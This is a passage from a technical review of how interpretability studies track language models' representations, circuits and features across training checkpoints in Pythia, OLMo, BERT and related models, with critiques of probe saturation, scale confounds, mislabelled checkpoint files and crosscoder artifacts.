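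To separate rotation from loss, researchers can align the checkpoints before applying the frozen probe. They run the same sentences through both and put the activations in two matrices, *H*_early and *H*_late, with one row per sentence. They then find the rotation or reflection *R* that minimises

‖*H*_early *R* − *H*_late‖²

The solution is *R* = *UV*ᵀ, where *USV*ᵀ is the singular value decomposition of *H*_earlyᵀ*H*_late. In the example above, *R* turns (1, 0) into (0, 1), and the frozen probe works again. Because *R* preserves all distances, it can't separate sentences that were mixed together in the early model's representation. It can still overfit, so researchers should fit *R* and test the probe on different sentences. If the frozen probe fails even after alignment but a retrained one succeeds, the representation has changed in some way other than rotation.

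Individual neurons are easier to follow within one run than between seeds, because each unit keeps its place in the network during training, while unit 5 in one network has no special relation to unit 5 in a network trained from another seed. The mixture-of-experts study follows neurons within a run by feeding the same texts to every checkpoint, and it had to fix a mismatched tokenizer so that the models received identical tokens. Even within a run, a unit's function can change. Barez and colleagues cite work in which the components that carry out an algorithm changed while the algorithm stayed the same.

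### What else changes during training

Several quantities change along with whatever a researcher is studying, and each can produce a misleading trend.

| Quantity | How it can mislead | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Overall loss | Most scores improve as loss falls, so two abilities can rise together without being linked | Compare models of different sizes at equal loss, and track an unrelated ability |
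| Activation norms | An edit of fixed size can be huge early on and small later | Scale each edit to the natural variation at that checkpoint |
| Learning rate | Weights move less as the rate falls, so representations seem to settle | Continue training from one checkpoint at different rates |
| Data seen | A change may come from what the model has just read | Change the data order, and count tokens as well as steps |

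The first control has some support. Kendiukhov cites evidence that pretraining loss predicts a model's abilities better than its number of parameters does.

Activation norms can change greatly between checkpoints. In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) measured the typical size of the activation along a probe's direction in the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model. It grew from 0.038 at step 1,000 to 2.16 at the end of training, a factor of 57. A vector of length 1 added along that direction is therefore 26 times the typical size at step 1,000, but less than half the typical size at the end. If the effect of adding it changes over training, that doesn't by itself show that the model has started or stopped using the direction.

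Numerical precision can cause a similar trend. Okada and colleagues compressed the weights of the 70-million-parameter Pythia model to 8-bit integers, a common way to save memory. At the last layer, the compressed and full-precision versions agreed on the top prediction in 88% of cases at step 8,000, but in only 52% at step 143,000. A researcher who used the compressed files could mistake growing rounding error for a change in what the model had learned. Storing the weights in 16 bits and computing in 32 bits preserved every top prediction in their test.

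The learning rate is harder to control for, because it follows a fixed schedule. In Pythia, it falls for most of training, which might partly explain why the angles between probes shrink. To test this, a researcher would have to continue training from the same checkpoint with and without the fall. Continuing properly requires the optimizer state as well as the weights, because the optimizer uses running averages of past gradients to set the size of each update. Both are available for some newer models. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) started a new run from step 1,907,359 of OLMo 2 1B with the saved optimizer state, and Ai2's *Olmicro* collection includes the full training state for every checkpoint.

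Such branches can isolate one cause, but they can't replace training runs with independent seeds. Barez and colleagues describe experiments in which branches from early checkpoints could reach quite different solutions, while branches from later ones tended to reach closely related ones. Branches that split late will therefore understate how much full training runs vary.

### Files with the wrong weights

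All these controls depend on a file labelled "step 4,000" containing the weights from step 4,000. For Pythia-2.8B, the labels weren't always correct. W. Li found five generations of the model on Hugging Face, the site that hosts it (*Learning (to reproduce Pythia 2.8b) pretraining*, 2026). The first two had no visible problems. In the third, every checkpoint was a copy of the final weights from the earlier generations.

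In the current release, the fault in the standard model depended on which files a researcher loaded. The single-file versions held the same weights at every step, which would make any learning curve flat. The versions split into several files were copies of the deduplicated model at the matching step. The second fault is harder to notice because the curve looks normal but comes from another model. Issue 195 on EleutherAI's GitHub page, from March 2026, reported identical weights from step 0 to step 6,300. Li found the problem at every checkpoint and noted that EleutherAI was fixing the files.

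EleutherAI had also retrained the whole suite earlier to correct differences in training settings, and the old models are still available, according to its *Pythia-6.9B* page. A model's name and step number may therefore not be enough to identify its weights, so a study should give the exact version of the files.

Xun caught the duplicates by computing a hash of the weights at every checkpoint. A hash is a short string of characters computed from a file. Identical files always have the same hash, and different files almost never share one. Xun required all the hashes within a run to be different, then switched to a version of the model that passed this check.

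That rule would catch the single-file copies but not the split ones, which differ from step to step and match only the other model. Researchers should therefore also compare hashes between models, and compute each hash from the weights themselves, since two files can store the same weights in different formats. The problem also occurs outside Pythia. According to *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, the main release of OLMo 2 13B matches two checkpoints with different labels, one from step 223,000 of pretraining and one from step 4,000 of the middle stage.

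A hash can't show what data a model trained on. Li suspected that the deduplicated Pythia-2.8B had trained on the standard Pile, and tested this by restarting training from the model's step-0 weights on each version of the dataset. With 16 GPUs, the distance to the published weights was 2.36 for the standard Pile and 2.63 for the deduplicated one. The standard Pile also gave the closer match in every other set-up that compared the two. When Li ran the same test on the deduplicated 70-million-parameter model as a control, the deduplicated data gave the closer match, as expected. None of the reproductions was exact, and Li calls the evidence "convincing but not conclusive". If Li is right, a study that compared the two 2.8B models to measure the effect of removing duplicates would have compared two models trained on the same text.

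## What have probes shown about the order in which models learn?

Probes trained on successive checkpoints can detect grammatical information early in training, while scores on tests of factual knowledge improve later and less steadily. Several studies agree on this broad order but disagree about the details, often because they measured different things.

### Early studies of ALBERT, RoBERTa and BERT

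In *Pretrained Language Model Embryology*, Chiang, Huang and Lee (2020) trained ALBERT for a million steps. ALBERT is a version of BERT whose layers all share one set of weights, and they chose it partly because they wanted to store 1,000 checkpoints and its files are small. They then trained linear probes on layer 8 for two syntactic tasks, tagging parts of speech and labelling phrases. They also trained linear probes on that layer for two semantic tasks, working out which expressions refer to the same thing (coreference) and who did what to whom (semantic role labelling).

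The four curves looked similar, so Chiang and colleagues concluded that syntax and semantics develop at the same time. Both syntactic scores rose quickly for about 100,000 steps and then stopped improving. Role labelling peaked near step 150,000 and then fell slightly.

The order was clearer among types of word. When ALBERT had to reproduce the words in its input, it learned determiners and prepositions first, then verbs, adverbs, adjectives, nouns and finally proper nouns. It learned to fill in hidden words in a similar order, but more slowly. Frequency may explain much of this, since English has few determiners and uses them constantly, while most proper nouns are rare.

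"Pretrained Language Model Embryology: The Birth of ALBERT" tested factual knowledge during pretraining by having ALBERT complete templates such as "The native language of [X] is [Y]". Scores rose overall but fluctuated, and the final model wasn't always the best. The paper infers that ALBERT tends to forget facts it hasn't read about recently.

In *Probing Across Time*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2021) retrained RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, for a million steps and tested about 62 checkpoints. They reported that 97% of the improvement on linguistic probes came within the first 20% of updates. On most tests of facts and common sense, the model took more than half of training to reach 97% of its best score. Reasoning mostly failed to develop. RoBERTa was no better than chance at comparing the sizes of objects, and on questions such as whether chickens "always" or "never" have horns, it did best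 before any training.

Twenty per cent of this run is 200,000 steps, or about 25 billion tokens. Pythia reaches that many tokens by around step 12,000, because each of its steps uses about 16 times as much text. Step numbers from different studies therefore aren't comparable until they are converted to tokens.

Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and colleagues (2023), in *Subspace Chronicles*, used the five MultiBERTs runs that have intermediate checkpoints. The earliest trained checkpoint, at step 20,000, already did nearly as well as the final model on many tasks, so they retrained the first part of each run and saved 29 more checkpoints. They probed 290 models on nine tasks.

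Probe scores rose most steeply between training steps 1,000 and 10,000. Part-of-speech tagging and topic classification passed 90% of their final scores in that period. Scores for grammatical dependencies and coreference kept improving until about step 100,000, and those for recognising names improved beyond that. Sentiment and natural language inference scores rose again, by a smaller amount, after step 100,000. Results varied little between seeds, so this broad order doesn't depend on a single training run.

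### Where the accounts differ

Models seem to learn properties that a probe can mostly read from the word itself earlier than properties that depend on other words. The studies don't support a simple order in which syntax comes before semantics. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues say that models acquire syntax rapidly, after 0.5% of training, which fits their part-of-speech results. But dependencies, which are also syntax, levelled off ten times later, at about the same time as coreference. Semantic tags, which label each word's role in the meaning of a sentence, followed roughly the same early curve as parts of speech.

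Results also differ on when models learn topic. It was among the first tasks to level off in BERT, but Saphra and Lopez found that it took the longest to stabilise in their LSTM. They measured similarity to a separate network trained on topics, so both results could be right.

Researchers tested grammar and facts in different ways, which weakens the evidence that models learn facts later. Liu and colleagues trained classifiers to find parts of speech, but tested facts using the model's own answers. A fact could be decodable long before the model gives it as an answer. They also tested grammar without training a classifier, by checking whether RoBERTa preferred grammatical sentences to ungrammatical ones. It learned agreement and irregular verbs at least as fast as the classifiers suggested, though some other constructions took longer. Models therefore probably do learn facts later than grammar.

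Their 97% threshold may exaggerate this difference, though. They describe it as a share of the improvement but define it as a share of the best score. For example, a tagging probe that starts at 60% and peaks at 96% passes the threshold at 93.1%, after 92% of its total gain. A factual test that starts at zero passes only after 97% of its gain, and the last few points of a slow curve can take a long time.

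It is also not certain why factual scores fluctuate. Chiang and colleagues attribute this to forgetting, but they didn't test that explanation by changing the model's recent training data. Liu and colleagues shuffled all their training text before each pass to spread the relevant passages evenly. Factual and commonsense scores were still unstable, so recent training data is probably not the whole explanation.

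In the BERT runs, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues found that performance on most part-of-speech classes stopped improving by step 10,000, but performance on nouns continued to improve. Among named entities, times and numbers levelled off early, while people and organisations kept gaining. Grammar and knowledge seem to overlap in these results, so a probe for a "linguistic" property can keep improving because the model is learning about more words and more of the world.

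### Changes after the score levels off

A probe near its maximum score can't register much further change. Suppose the activations for singular and plural subjects form two bell-shaped groups along the probe's direction. The table shows the accuracy of a probe that draws its boundary halfway between them.

| Distance between the groups, in standard deviations | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 69% |
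| 2 | 84% |
| 6 | 99.9% |
| 12 | Over 99.99% |

Doubling the distance from 1 to 2 raises accuracy by 15 points, but doubling it from 6 to 12 prevents only about one mistake in a thousand sentences, an improvement that most test sets are too small to detect. Because of this effect, called saturation, a flat accuracy curve is weak evidence that the representation has stopped changing.

Müller-Eberstein and colleagues got around this by measuring codelength, which also charges for the complexity of the probe. The codelength for parts of speech went on shrinking after the score had levelled off. They also compared the directions that probes used at successive checkpoints. A probe with several classes uses several directions, which together span a subspace. If the columns of *Q*_A and *Q*_B are perpendicular unit vectors spanning two such subspaces, the angles between them are

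angleᵢ = arccos(*s*ᵢ)

where the *s*ᵢ are the singular values of *Q*_Aᵀ*Q*_B. If each subspace has only one direction, this is the ordinary angle between two lines. An angle of 0 degrees means that the directions coincide, and 90 degrees means that they are perpendicular.

Between steps 1,000 and 10,000, the subspaces turned by about 45 degrees from one checkpoint to the next. By the end of training, this fell to between 5 and 20 degrees. The later checkpoints are also roughly 100 times further apart on average, so rotation per step slowed far more than those angles suggest. As in Pythia, the directions kept moving after the scores had settled, although some of the remaining angle may come from noise in the probes.

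Probes from networks with different seeds were more than 80 degrees apart. The researchers take this to mean that initial conditions strongly affect how a model represents a task. But these networks don't share a coordinate system, so their probes could be this far apart even if their representations differed only by a rotation.

The most useful layers also changed during training. The researchers let each probe use a weighted mix of all the layers and recorded the average depth of that mix. Between steps 100 and 1,000, the probes for every task relied on the lower half of the network. The average depth then rose until around step 10,000, and the averages for different tasks gradually moved apart until about step 500,000. By the end, the syntax probes relied on the middle layers, and the sentiment and inference probes relied on higher ones. Earlier work had found a similar arrangement in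 fully trained models, and it evidently takes shape long after most of the probes' scores have levelled off.

### Moral words and moral contexts in OLMo

*When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) studied a newer model, OLMo-2 1B, using 37 checkpoints saved every 1,000 steps from step 0 to step 36,000. These steps make up under 5% of the model's training, but they cover the period in which probe scores rise. The probes classified sentences from closely matched pairs, using the average activation over each sentence.

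In one set of sentence pairs, the moral difference came from a single word, as in "She betrayed the woman" and "She greeted the woman". In another set, which Reblitz-Richardson calls compositional pairs, the moral difference was meant to depend on context. For example, someone lies to her parents either to "protect" her brother or to "humiliate" him. Reblitz-Richardson defined onset as the first checkpoint where accuracy, averaged over all 16 layers, reached 70%. The table also gives the accuracy of a simple classifier based only on which words a sentence contains.

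| Contrast | Accuracy from words alone | Onset (step) | Accuracy at step 36,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single moral word | 0.86 | 1,000 | 0.960 |
| Single sentiment word | 0.80 | 2,000 | 0.976 |
| Moral difference in context | 0.63 | 5,000 | 0.769 |
| Grammatical or ungrammatical | 0.59 | 6,000 | 0.774 |

The order of the onsets exactly matches the second column. The probe succeeds earlier when the sentences are easier to separate by their words, so the sequence could reflect the difficulty of the datasets rather than the order in which the model learns. Reblitz-Richardson accepts this and doesn't base the argument on onset order.

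The order of the last two contrasts is especially uncertain. The compositional onset of 5,000 comes from averaging four ways of splitting the data, which gave 4,000, 4,000, 7,000 and 7,000. Two of the four splits therefore put the compositional onset after grammar, which has only one split. All the results come from a single training run.

A better test is to train the probe on three types of compositional pair and test it on a fourth, which shares almost no contrasting words with the others. At the end of training, accuracy on the unseen type averaged 0.848, compared with 0.598 for the words-only classifier. Early in training, the probe's accuracy on this type rose from near chance to above 0.70 by step 3,000 and levelled off at around 0.82 by step 9,000. By this measure, the model distinguished the contexts about 2,000 steps earlier than the averaged probe suggests.

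This is good evidence that the probe hadn't just memorised particular words, but weaker evidence that the model had combined them into a moral judgement. The words-only classifier treats words as unrelated, so it can't apply what it learned from "protect" to "innocent". A language model's word vectors do capture such similarities, and "protect", "safe" and "innocent" all sound more positive than "humiliate", "hurt" and "guilty". A probe could succeed on unseen pairs by using that difference in tone. A baseline that averaged ordinary word vectors would help to show whether the probe relied on tone or on a moral judgement.

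### How much noise can a probe withstand?

The single-word moral probe reached about 94% accuracy by step 4,000 and then barely moved. To look for later changes, Reblitz-Richardson added random noise to the activations until the probe failed. For a probe at a given layer, the critical noise is

σ* = the smallest tested σ at which accuracy falls below 60%

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise added to each number in the activation. The probe is trained on clean activations and doesn't change during the test. A representation with a low σ* is called fragile.

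Suppose a linear probe classifies every activation correctly, and each activation is a distance *m* from the probe's boundary. Only noise along the probe's direction can push an activation across the boundary, so accuracy on the noisy activations is the probability that it doesn't. Accuracy falls to 60% when σ is about 4*m*. For a linear probe, critical noise therefore measures how far the activations are from the boundary, and this distance can keep growing after accuracy has reached its maximum.

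Critical noise doesn't show why a model's activations are far from the probe's boundary. If one unit is 2 for plural subjects and −2 for singular ones, the distance is 2. If four units each hold 1 or −1 instead, the best probe averages out some of their noise, and the distance is again 2. Both models have the same critical noise, although the first has one strong signal and the second has four weaker copies. Reblitz-Richardson says that the measure doesn't separate these contributions. It also doesn't show whether the model uses the information, because researchers add the noise to the probe's input, not to the running model.

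The measure is also coarse, because the main experiment on the single-word pairs tested only seven noise levels, from 0.1 to 100, each about three times the last. A small change in the representation can therefore leave a layer's result unchanged or shift it by a factor of about three.

### Could the size of the activations explain the result?

Between steps 4,000 and 36,000, average critical noise fell from 18.3 to 4.7 while accuracy stayed at about 95%. The representation appeared to have become much more fragile, which accuracy did not reflect.

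But activations also change in size during training, which alone can produce such a decline. If every activation halves and the probe adjusts, the distance to the boundary halves and so does σ*, with no change in accuracy.

Reblitz-Richardson controls for this by measuring noise relative to the typical size of the activations at each layer. With this scaling, critical noise no longer declined but stayed roughly flat, at 13.8 to 15.0. Activations must therefore have shrunk, roughly speaking, over this period, whereas Xun measured growth along a probe's direction in Pythia. The same correction reduced the advantage of late layers over early ones from a factor of about 7–15 to about 2.

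Raw critical noise fell over training but the scaled version didn't, so scale also distorts comparisons between checkpoints, even at the same layer. This contradicts the paper's description of the confound as "strictly cross-layer", meaning that it affects only comparisons between layers. The revised paper finds that scale distorts comparisons between separately fine-tuned models too.

Once corrected for scale, fragility was about as flat as accuracy during pretraining, which undermines the claim that it revealed a change accuracy had missed. The fine-tuning experiment offers more support for the idea that fragility detects something accuracy doesn't, but the evidence is still thin. Reblitz-Richardson trained copies of the step-1,000 model on moral stories, on blunt statements such as "Stealing is wrong", or on unrelated text. All three reached 74–75% accuracy, but the model trained on blunt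 statements was the most fragile, even after correction for scale. The corrected gap between it and the model trained on stories was 0.44 (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.91).

### Concept Energy

*Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* addresses the limits of probe accuracy in another way. It tests whether the training loss is especially sensitive to the directions that a probe uses.

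For each activation, the gradient *g* points in the direction in which a small change would raise the loss fastest. The researchers add up the squared lengths of these gradients over many tokens and calculate how much of the total lies in the probe's subspace:

share = Σ‖*U*ᵀ*g*‖² / Σ‖*g*‖²

The columns of *U* are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace. Some of this share may have nothing to do with the concept, so they repeat the calculation for a control probe trained on random labels, as in Hewitt and Liang's test of selectivity. Concept Energy is

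log₂(share for the real probe / share for the control probe)

The paper first divides each share by the share expected from a random subspace of the same size, but this step cancels out because the two subspaces are equally large. If the real probe's subspace contains 3% of the squared gradient and the control's contains 1.5%, Concept Energy is 1. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, the median for parts of speech from step 64 onwards was 0.38, so the real probe's share was about 30% larger than the control's.

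Scaling all the activations by the same factor doesn't affect Concept Energy. If activations double and the rest of the network adjusts to compensate, every gradient halves, and the shares stay the same. It therefore avoids the main problem with raw critical noise.

The researchers measured Concept Energy for 12 concepts at 19 checkpoints of two Pythia models, with 410 million and one billion parameters. Five concepts were statistics such as how common a word is, four were syntactic and three were semantic. For each concept, the researchers compared when Concept Energy first clearly peaked with when decodability, measured as selectivity, rose most steeply on a logarithmic time scale. The peak came before the steepest rise for 11 of the 12 concepts in the smaller model and 9 in the larger one.

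The result depends on which point on the energy curve is compared with the steepest rise in decodability. The counts below show how many concepts reached that point before, at about the same time as, or after the rise.

| Energy event | 410M: before / same / after | 1B: before / same / after |
|---|---|---|
| First clear peak | 11 / 1 / 0 | 9 / 2 / 1 |
| Highest point | 8 / 2 / 2 | 7 / 3 / 2 |
| Half of the total energy over log time | 4 / 5 / 3 | 4 / 5 / 3 |

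About 45% of the curves for individual layers had more than one peak, so choosing the first one favours an early date. The researchers chose it because their hypothesis concerns when the loss first becomes sensitive to a concept. That is reasonable, but the table supports only the claim that this sensitivity often begins early, not that most of it comes before the concept becomes decodable. In a separate test of subject-verb agreement in the smaller model, the first peak was near step 357 and the steepest rise in decodability was near step 297, which count as the same time under their rule.

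Because the same probe supplies both curves, its errors could create a false relationship between them. To check for this, the researchers also trained separate probes on two halves of the data, took one curve from each, and got the same timing as before. But they did this only for parts of speech in the smaller model, the one concept there for which energy had no lead. They did not test whether energy's lead for the other 11 concepts would survive.

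Even a reliable lead wouldn't show that the loss gradients caused the model to learn the concept. Squaring the gradients discards their signs. Suppose the loss pushes half of the plural activations up along the direction for grammatical number and half down, and does the same to the singular ones. The squared gradients are large, but the pushes don't separate singular from plural. The gradients also describe changes to activations, whereas training changes weights, and each weight change affects many activations at once.

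A common cause could also produce this order. If attention starts to bring in useful context at step 200, the loss might become sensitive to certain directions immediately, while a probe can't read the concept from them until several hundred training steps later. The researchers warn that Concept Energy isn't evidence that a model uses a concept. To test whether the gradients cause the model to learn the concept, someone would have to block the part of the gradients in the concept's subspace during training, and check whether the concept becomes decodable later than it does when they block an equally large part elsewhere.

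## What have interventions shown about how mechanisms form?

Probes trained at successive checkpoints show when a property becomes readable from a model's activations, but not how the model comes to use it. To study that, researchers repeat interventions at checkpoints throughout training and look for the positions, attention heads or features that start to affect the model's output.

### Relay points in a Pythia model

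Arora and colleagues followed two constructions through the training of the one-billion-parameter Pythia model. One involves "any", which English allows after a negated subject. "No athlete that loved the ministers has landed" can continue with "any", but if the sentence begins with "The", it needs "some". The other is a filler-gap dependency, in which a question word stands in for a noun that is missing later in the sentence. After "My friend reported that the uncle forged the painting with the help of", the model should predict "him". If "who" replaces "that", it should predict a full stop.

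They repeated CausalGym's one-direction swaps at each checkpoint, at every layer and position, with both DAS and probe directions.

| Construction | Step | Where the swap changes the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| "any" | 1,000 | "No" or "The", in all but the last layer, and "landed" |
| "any" | 2,000 | "has" joins in the middle layers, and the first word now matters only in early layers |
| "any" | 3,000 | "that" joins |
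| Filler-gap | 2,000 | "who" or "that", the next word ("the"), and the final word |
| Filler-gap | After 10,000 | "forged" joins |

In both cases, the model first learns to move information directly from the changed word to the position where it makes its prediction, and later adds intermediate steps. Arora and colleagues conclude that it learns these mechanisms in discrete stages, not gradually.

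The checkpoints are too far apart to support a claim that strong. Steps 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 are consecutive public checkpoints, so the effect at "has" could have grown smoothly for a thousand steps and still look abrupt. Positions in a sentence are also discrete, so even a mechanism that grows smoothly will seem to gain its relay points one at a time. The result also comes from a single training run, and researchers can't use the extra Pythia seeds to check the order in this model because those seeds only cover models up to 410 million parameters.

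DAS also found effects at every checkpoint, even at step 0, before any training, so a DAS effect alone can't show that a position has begun to matter. Swaps along a probe's direction mostly identified the same positions, so the order of the relay points is more believable than the size of the effects.

### Patching whole activations

In *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, Kumon and Yanaka (2026) patched whole activations instead of learned directions. They studied seven filler-gap constructions in the same Pythia model, at steps 1,000, 2,000, 3,000, 4,000, 10,000 and 143,000. By the end of training, the model relied heavily on the same three attention heads for all seven, two in layer 7 and one in layer 9. Increasing these heads' outputs by up to 50% improved or maintained the model's accuracy on separate filler-gap tests. It also helped with verb agreement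 across a distracting noun, so the heads may track sentence structure more generally. Kumon and Yanaka found no such shared mechanism across eight contexts that allow "any" or "ever".

The effects of patching rose steadily over the six checkpoints, and faster in earlier layers. For embedded questions, such as "The man knows who the teacher liked", effects in the residual stream were close to their final level by step 4,000. For pseudo-clefts, which begin with phrases like "Who the dancer is listening to", effects were still below their final level at step 10,000. Kumon and Yanaka attribute this to frequency, since embedded questions are about 15 times as common in an annotated corpus of English. That is plausible, and the other constructions followed the same trend. But the corpus isn't the one Pythia was trained on, and the model also has to predict different tokens in the two tests, a full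 stop after an embedded question and "is" after a pseudo-cleft.

It is hard to tell whether the steady rise is evidence against discrete stages, because both studies measured effects in log odds without dividing by the total difference between the two sentences. If that difference grows from 2 to 6 as the model becomes more confident, and a site accounts for half of it throughout, the measured effect triples from 1 to 3 even though the site's share hasn't changed. Growing confidence can't easily explain why effects rose faster in early layers than in late ones, so some of the change is probably real, and plotting each site's share would show how much.

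Kumon and Yanaka also compared patching with DAS on sentences with new words and templates. The patching results barely changed, but the DAS results did not generalize. Arora and colleagues tested DAS only on sentences from the templates it was trained on, which is another reason to put more weight on their probe results.

### The same algorithm with different heads

A position can stay important while the components that write to it change. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) looked for circuits at each of Pythia's 154 checkpoints, in models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They defined a circuit as a small set of connections that keeps at least 80% of the model's performance on a task when every other connection carries activations from a corrupted prompt. They ranked connections with a version of attribution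 patching and searched for the smallest set that met this threshold.

They studied the name task with Mary and John in most detail. The finished 160-million-parameter model solves it in three steps:

1. Induction heads signal that "John" has already appeared.
2. Other heads, called S-inhibition heads, use this signal to steer attention away from "John".
3. Name-mover heads copy "Mary" to the output, while copy-suppression heads push down the repeated name.

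Name-mover heads appeared after 2 to 8 billion tokens (roughly steps 1,000 to 4,000) in models of different sizes, either as the models learned the task or just before.

Individual heads changed function during training. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head in layer 4 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped being one at about 30 billion. Another head raised the probability of the next item in a series, such as "12" after "11". It lost this behaviour late in training, just as a head in the last layer gained it. The model's performance stayed stable through these changes, much as agreement did when control passed between heads in the runs that Yao and colleagues studied. Tigges and colleagues suggest that self-repair may help keep performance stable when heads change function, but they didn't test this.

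To find out whether the algorithm survived, they measured how much each step depended on the expected heads:

importance = effect of ablating the expected heads / effect of ablating every component that could feed the same target

If a different mechanism took over, the numerator of this fraction would shrink and the ratio would fall. Instead, the ratios generally stayed above 50%, and above 70% for the name-mover and copy-suppression heads, with no dramatic shifts when individual heads changed function. However, the test began only once every expected type of head was present, so it can't show whether the model used a different algorithm before that. A ratio of 50% is also low enough that heads outside the description could contribute substantially.

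Tigges and colleagues also measured how much each circuit's components overlapped between successive checkpoints. Circuits were more stable in larger models, but the circuit for choosing between "he" and "she" changed considerably late in training. Some of that change may come from the search method, because a tiny shift in a connection's estimated importance can move it across the cut-off for inclusion in the circuit. Tigges and colleagues warn that circuits might be less stable in other model families or on harder tasks, which allow more kinds of solution.

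### Factual recall in OLMo

Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *Time Course MechInterp*, followed 160 facts through the training of OLMo-7B, using 40 snapshots from the first 200,000 steps and the final model, from about step 652,000. Activation patching required too much computation at this scale, so they used information flow routes, which trace backwards through the network from the predicted token and keep the connections that contribute more than a set amount. This method doesn't change any activations, so it shows what contributed to a prediction but not whether it was necessary.

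The researchers classified each attention head by the tokens it contributed to. General heads contributed to many tokens of all kinds. Relation heads contributed mainly to the answers for one relation, such as countries' capitals, and answer-specific heads contributed mainly to the answers for individual facts.

| Attention heads | First snapshot | Final model |
|---|---|---|
| General | 94 | 233 |
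| Relation | 8 | 78 |
| Answer-specific | 11 | 99 |
| All active heads | 113 | 423 |

The table shows the mix of active heads becoming more specialised, with the share of general heads falling from 83% to 55%. Hakimi and colleagues describe this as early reliance on general components that later specialise, but a typical general head didn't become a specialist. General heads kept their role from one snapshot to the next 95% of the time, and many specialists had previously been inactive. Specialists that changed role without becoming inactive tended to become more general.

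Answer-specific heads changed most. Between successive snapshots, only 48% of them kept that role, while 29% became inactive. Even at the last snapshot before the final model, their overlap with the final set was only 0.2, where 1 means identical sets. This overlap is a less informative measure of how quickly heads changed, because the two models are about 450,000 steps apart, more than two-thirds of the whole run.

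Part of this turnover may come from how the roles are defined. A head counts as a relation head if its average contribution to the relation's answers is above 0.1. For a relation with 14 facts, a head that is active for one answer averages 0.07 and counts as answer-specific. If it becomes active for a second answer, its average rises to 0.14 and it becomes a relation head. Hakimi and colleagues report that the overall trends held for a reasonable range of thresholds, but this doesn't show how many of the individual switches came from a single extra fact.

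The feed-forward layers (MLPs) looked much more stable, and most stayed general. The researchers advise caution because they used a much higher threshold for these layers, and because each layer contains many neurons whose separate changes could cancel out or go unnoticed. Comparing whole MLPs with single attention heads is bound to make the MLPs look steadier.

The model also learned some facts much earlier than others, reaching 80% accuracy on "location" relations by step 25,000 but on people's names only by step 70,000. The right name was often among its ten most likely answers before it ranked first, so much of what the model still had to learn was how to choose between candidates. Hakimi and colleagues point out that the training data contain many more mentions of prominent people than of places. I would emphasize the number of plausible answers, since their "location" group also includes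 athletes' sports and countries' official languages.

### Crosscoders

Because heads change jobs, some researchers track features instead, meaning directions in the activations that respond to a recognisable pattern. A sparse autoencoder can find such features in one checkpoint, but separate autoencoders for two checkpoints give two unrelated lists. A crosscoder trains on several checkpoints at once. For each token, it reads the activations from all of them and computes one shared list of feature strengths, *f*, most of which are zero. It then rebuilds the activation *h* at each checkpoint *c* from that checkpoint's own set of vectors:

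*ĥ*_c = Σᵢ *f*ᵢ *d*ᵢ,c + *b*_c

The standard version trains by minimising

Σ_c ‖*h*_c − *ĥ*_c‖² + λ Σ_c Σᵢ *f*ᵢ ‖*d*ᵢ,c‖

The first part penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises strong features and long vectors, which keeps the list sparse. If a feature's vector has length 0 at one checkpoint and 2 at the next, researchers usually infer that the model acquired the feature in between.

Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, trained crosscoders on 32 checkpoints of two Pythia models, with 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters. Some features existed in the random network at step 0, dipped and recovered around step 128, then slowly faded. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000 and then lasted. Feature directions also turned sharply around then, ending up nearly perpendicular to their earlier directions.

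In the larger model, features that respond to the previous token appeared mainly between steps 1,000 and 5,000. Features for repeated sequences or particular kinds of context mostly appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000. More complex features tended to peak later, but the correlation was only 0.31 in a sample of 100 features whose complexity was rated by a language model.

In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2026) compared three checkpoints at a time in Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM models with about a billion parameters. In Pythia, they used steps 512, 2,000 and 143,000. Early features often detected particular words or endings, such as "woman" or "-ists", while later ones included detectors for prepositions and for nouns formed from verbs. New features kept appearing after accuracy had levelled off. The shift towards abstraction wasn't uniform, since two of the nine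 important features specific to the final checkpoint detected line breaks. In BLOOM, which was trained on many languages, some single-language features were replaced by features shared between several languages.

### Tying features to behaviour

A feature can appear without affecting any prediction, so both groups estimated how much each feature contributed to choosing the right verb. Ge and colleagues applied attribution patching to the features, averaging the gradient over ten points between the paired sentences. For sentences like "The teachers near the desk are", features for plural nouns came first, and features marking the phrase between the noun and the verb, or the end of that phrase, came later. Removing a few dozen top features disrupted the behaviour, and keeping only those features largely preserved it. On the name task, keeping only the top features wasn't enough to preserve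 the behaviour.

Bayazit and colleagues estimated the effect of setting each feature to zero, then calculated each checkpoint's share:

share at *c* = |effect at *c*| / sum of |effects| at all the checkpoints

A share of 1 means the feature matters only at that checkpoint. Because the formula drops the signs, a feature that favours the right verb early and the wrong one later counts as shared. When the researchers removed important features one at a time, the relative damage at two checkpoints correlated with these shares at 0.945 in Pythia and 0.952 in OLMo. Shares based on vector lengths alone correlated less strongly, at 0.787 and 0.843.

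These correlations show that the estimates predict the effect of removing a feature within the crosscoder, but not that a concept was absent from an earlier checkpoint. If the crosscoder gives a feature a vector of length zero at that checkpoint, removing the feature changes nothing, even if the model represents the concept.

### Can the dictionary create births and deaths?

*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) identified two ways the standard loss can make a shared concept look specific to one model.

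The penalty can shrink a weak feature's vector to zero. Suppose a feature has strength 1, λ is 1, and the activation contains an amount *a* of the concept. Training sets the vector length *r* to minimise (*a* − *r*)² + *r*. The best length is *a* − 0.5, or zero if *a* is below 0.5. A concept that grows from 0.4 to 3 between two checkpoints therefore gets lengths of 0 and 2.5, so it appears to have formed between them even though the earlier model already had it.

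The crosscoder can also split one concept into two features. A single feature with length 1 at both checkpoints incurs a penalty of 2 when its strength is 1. Two features that fire on the same tokens at that strength, each with length 1 at only one checkpoint, also incur a total penalty of 2. Both solutions have the same loss, but the second looks as if one feature disappeared and another formed.

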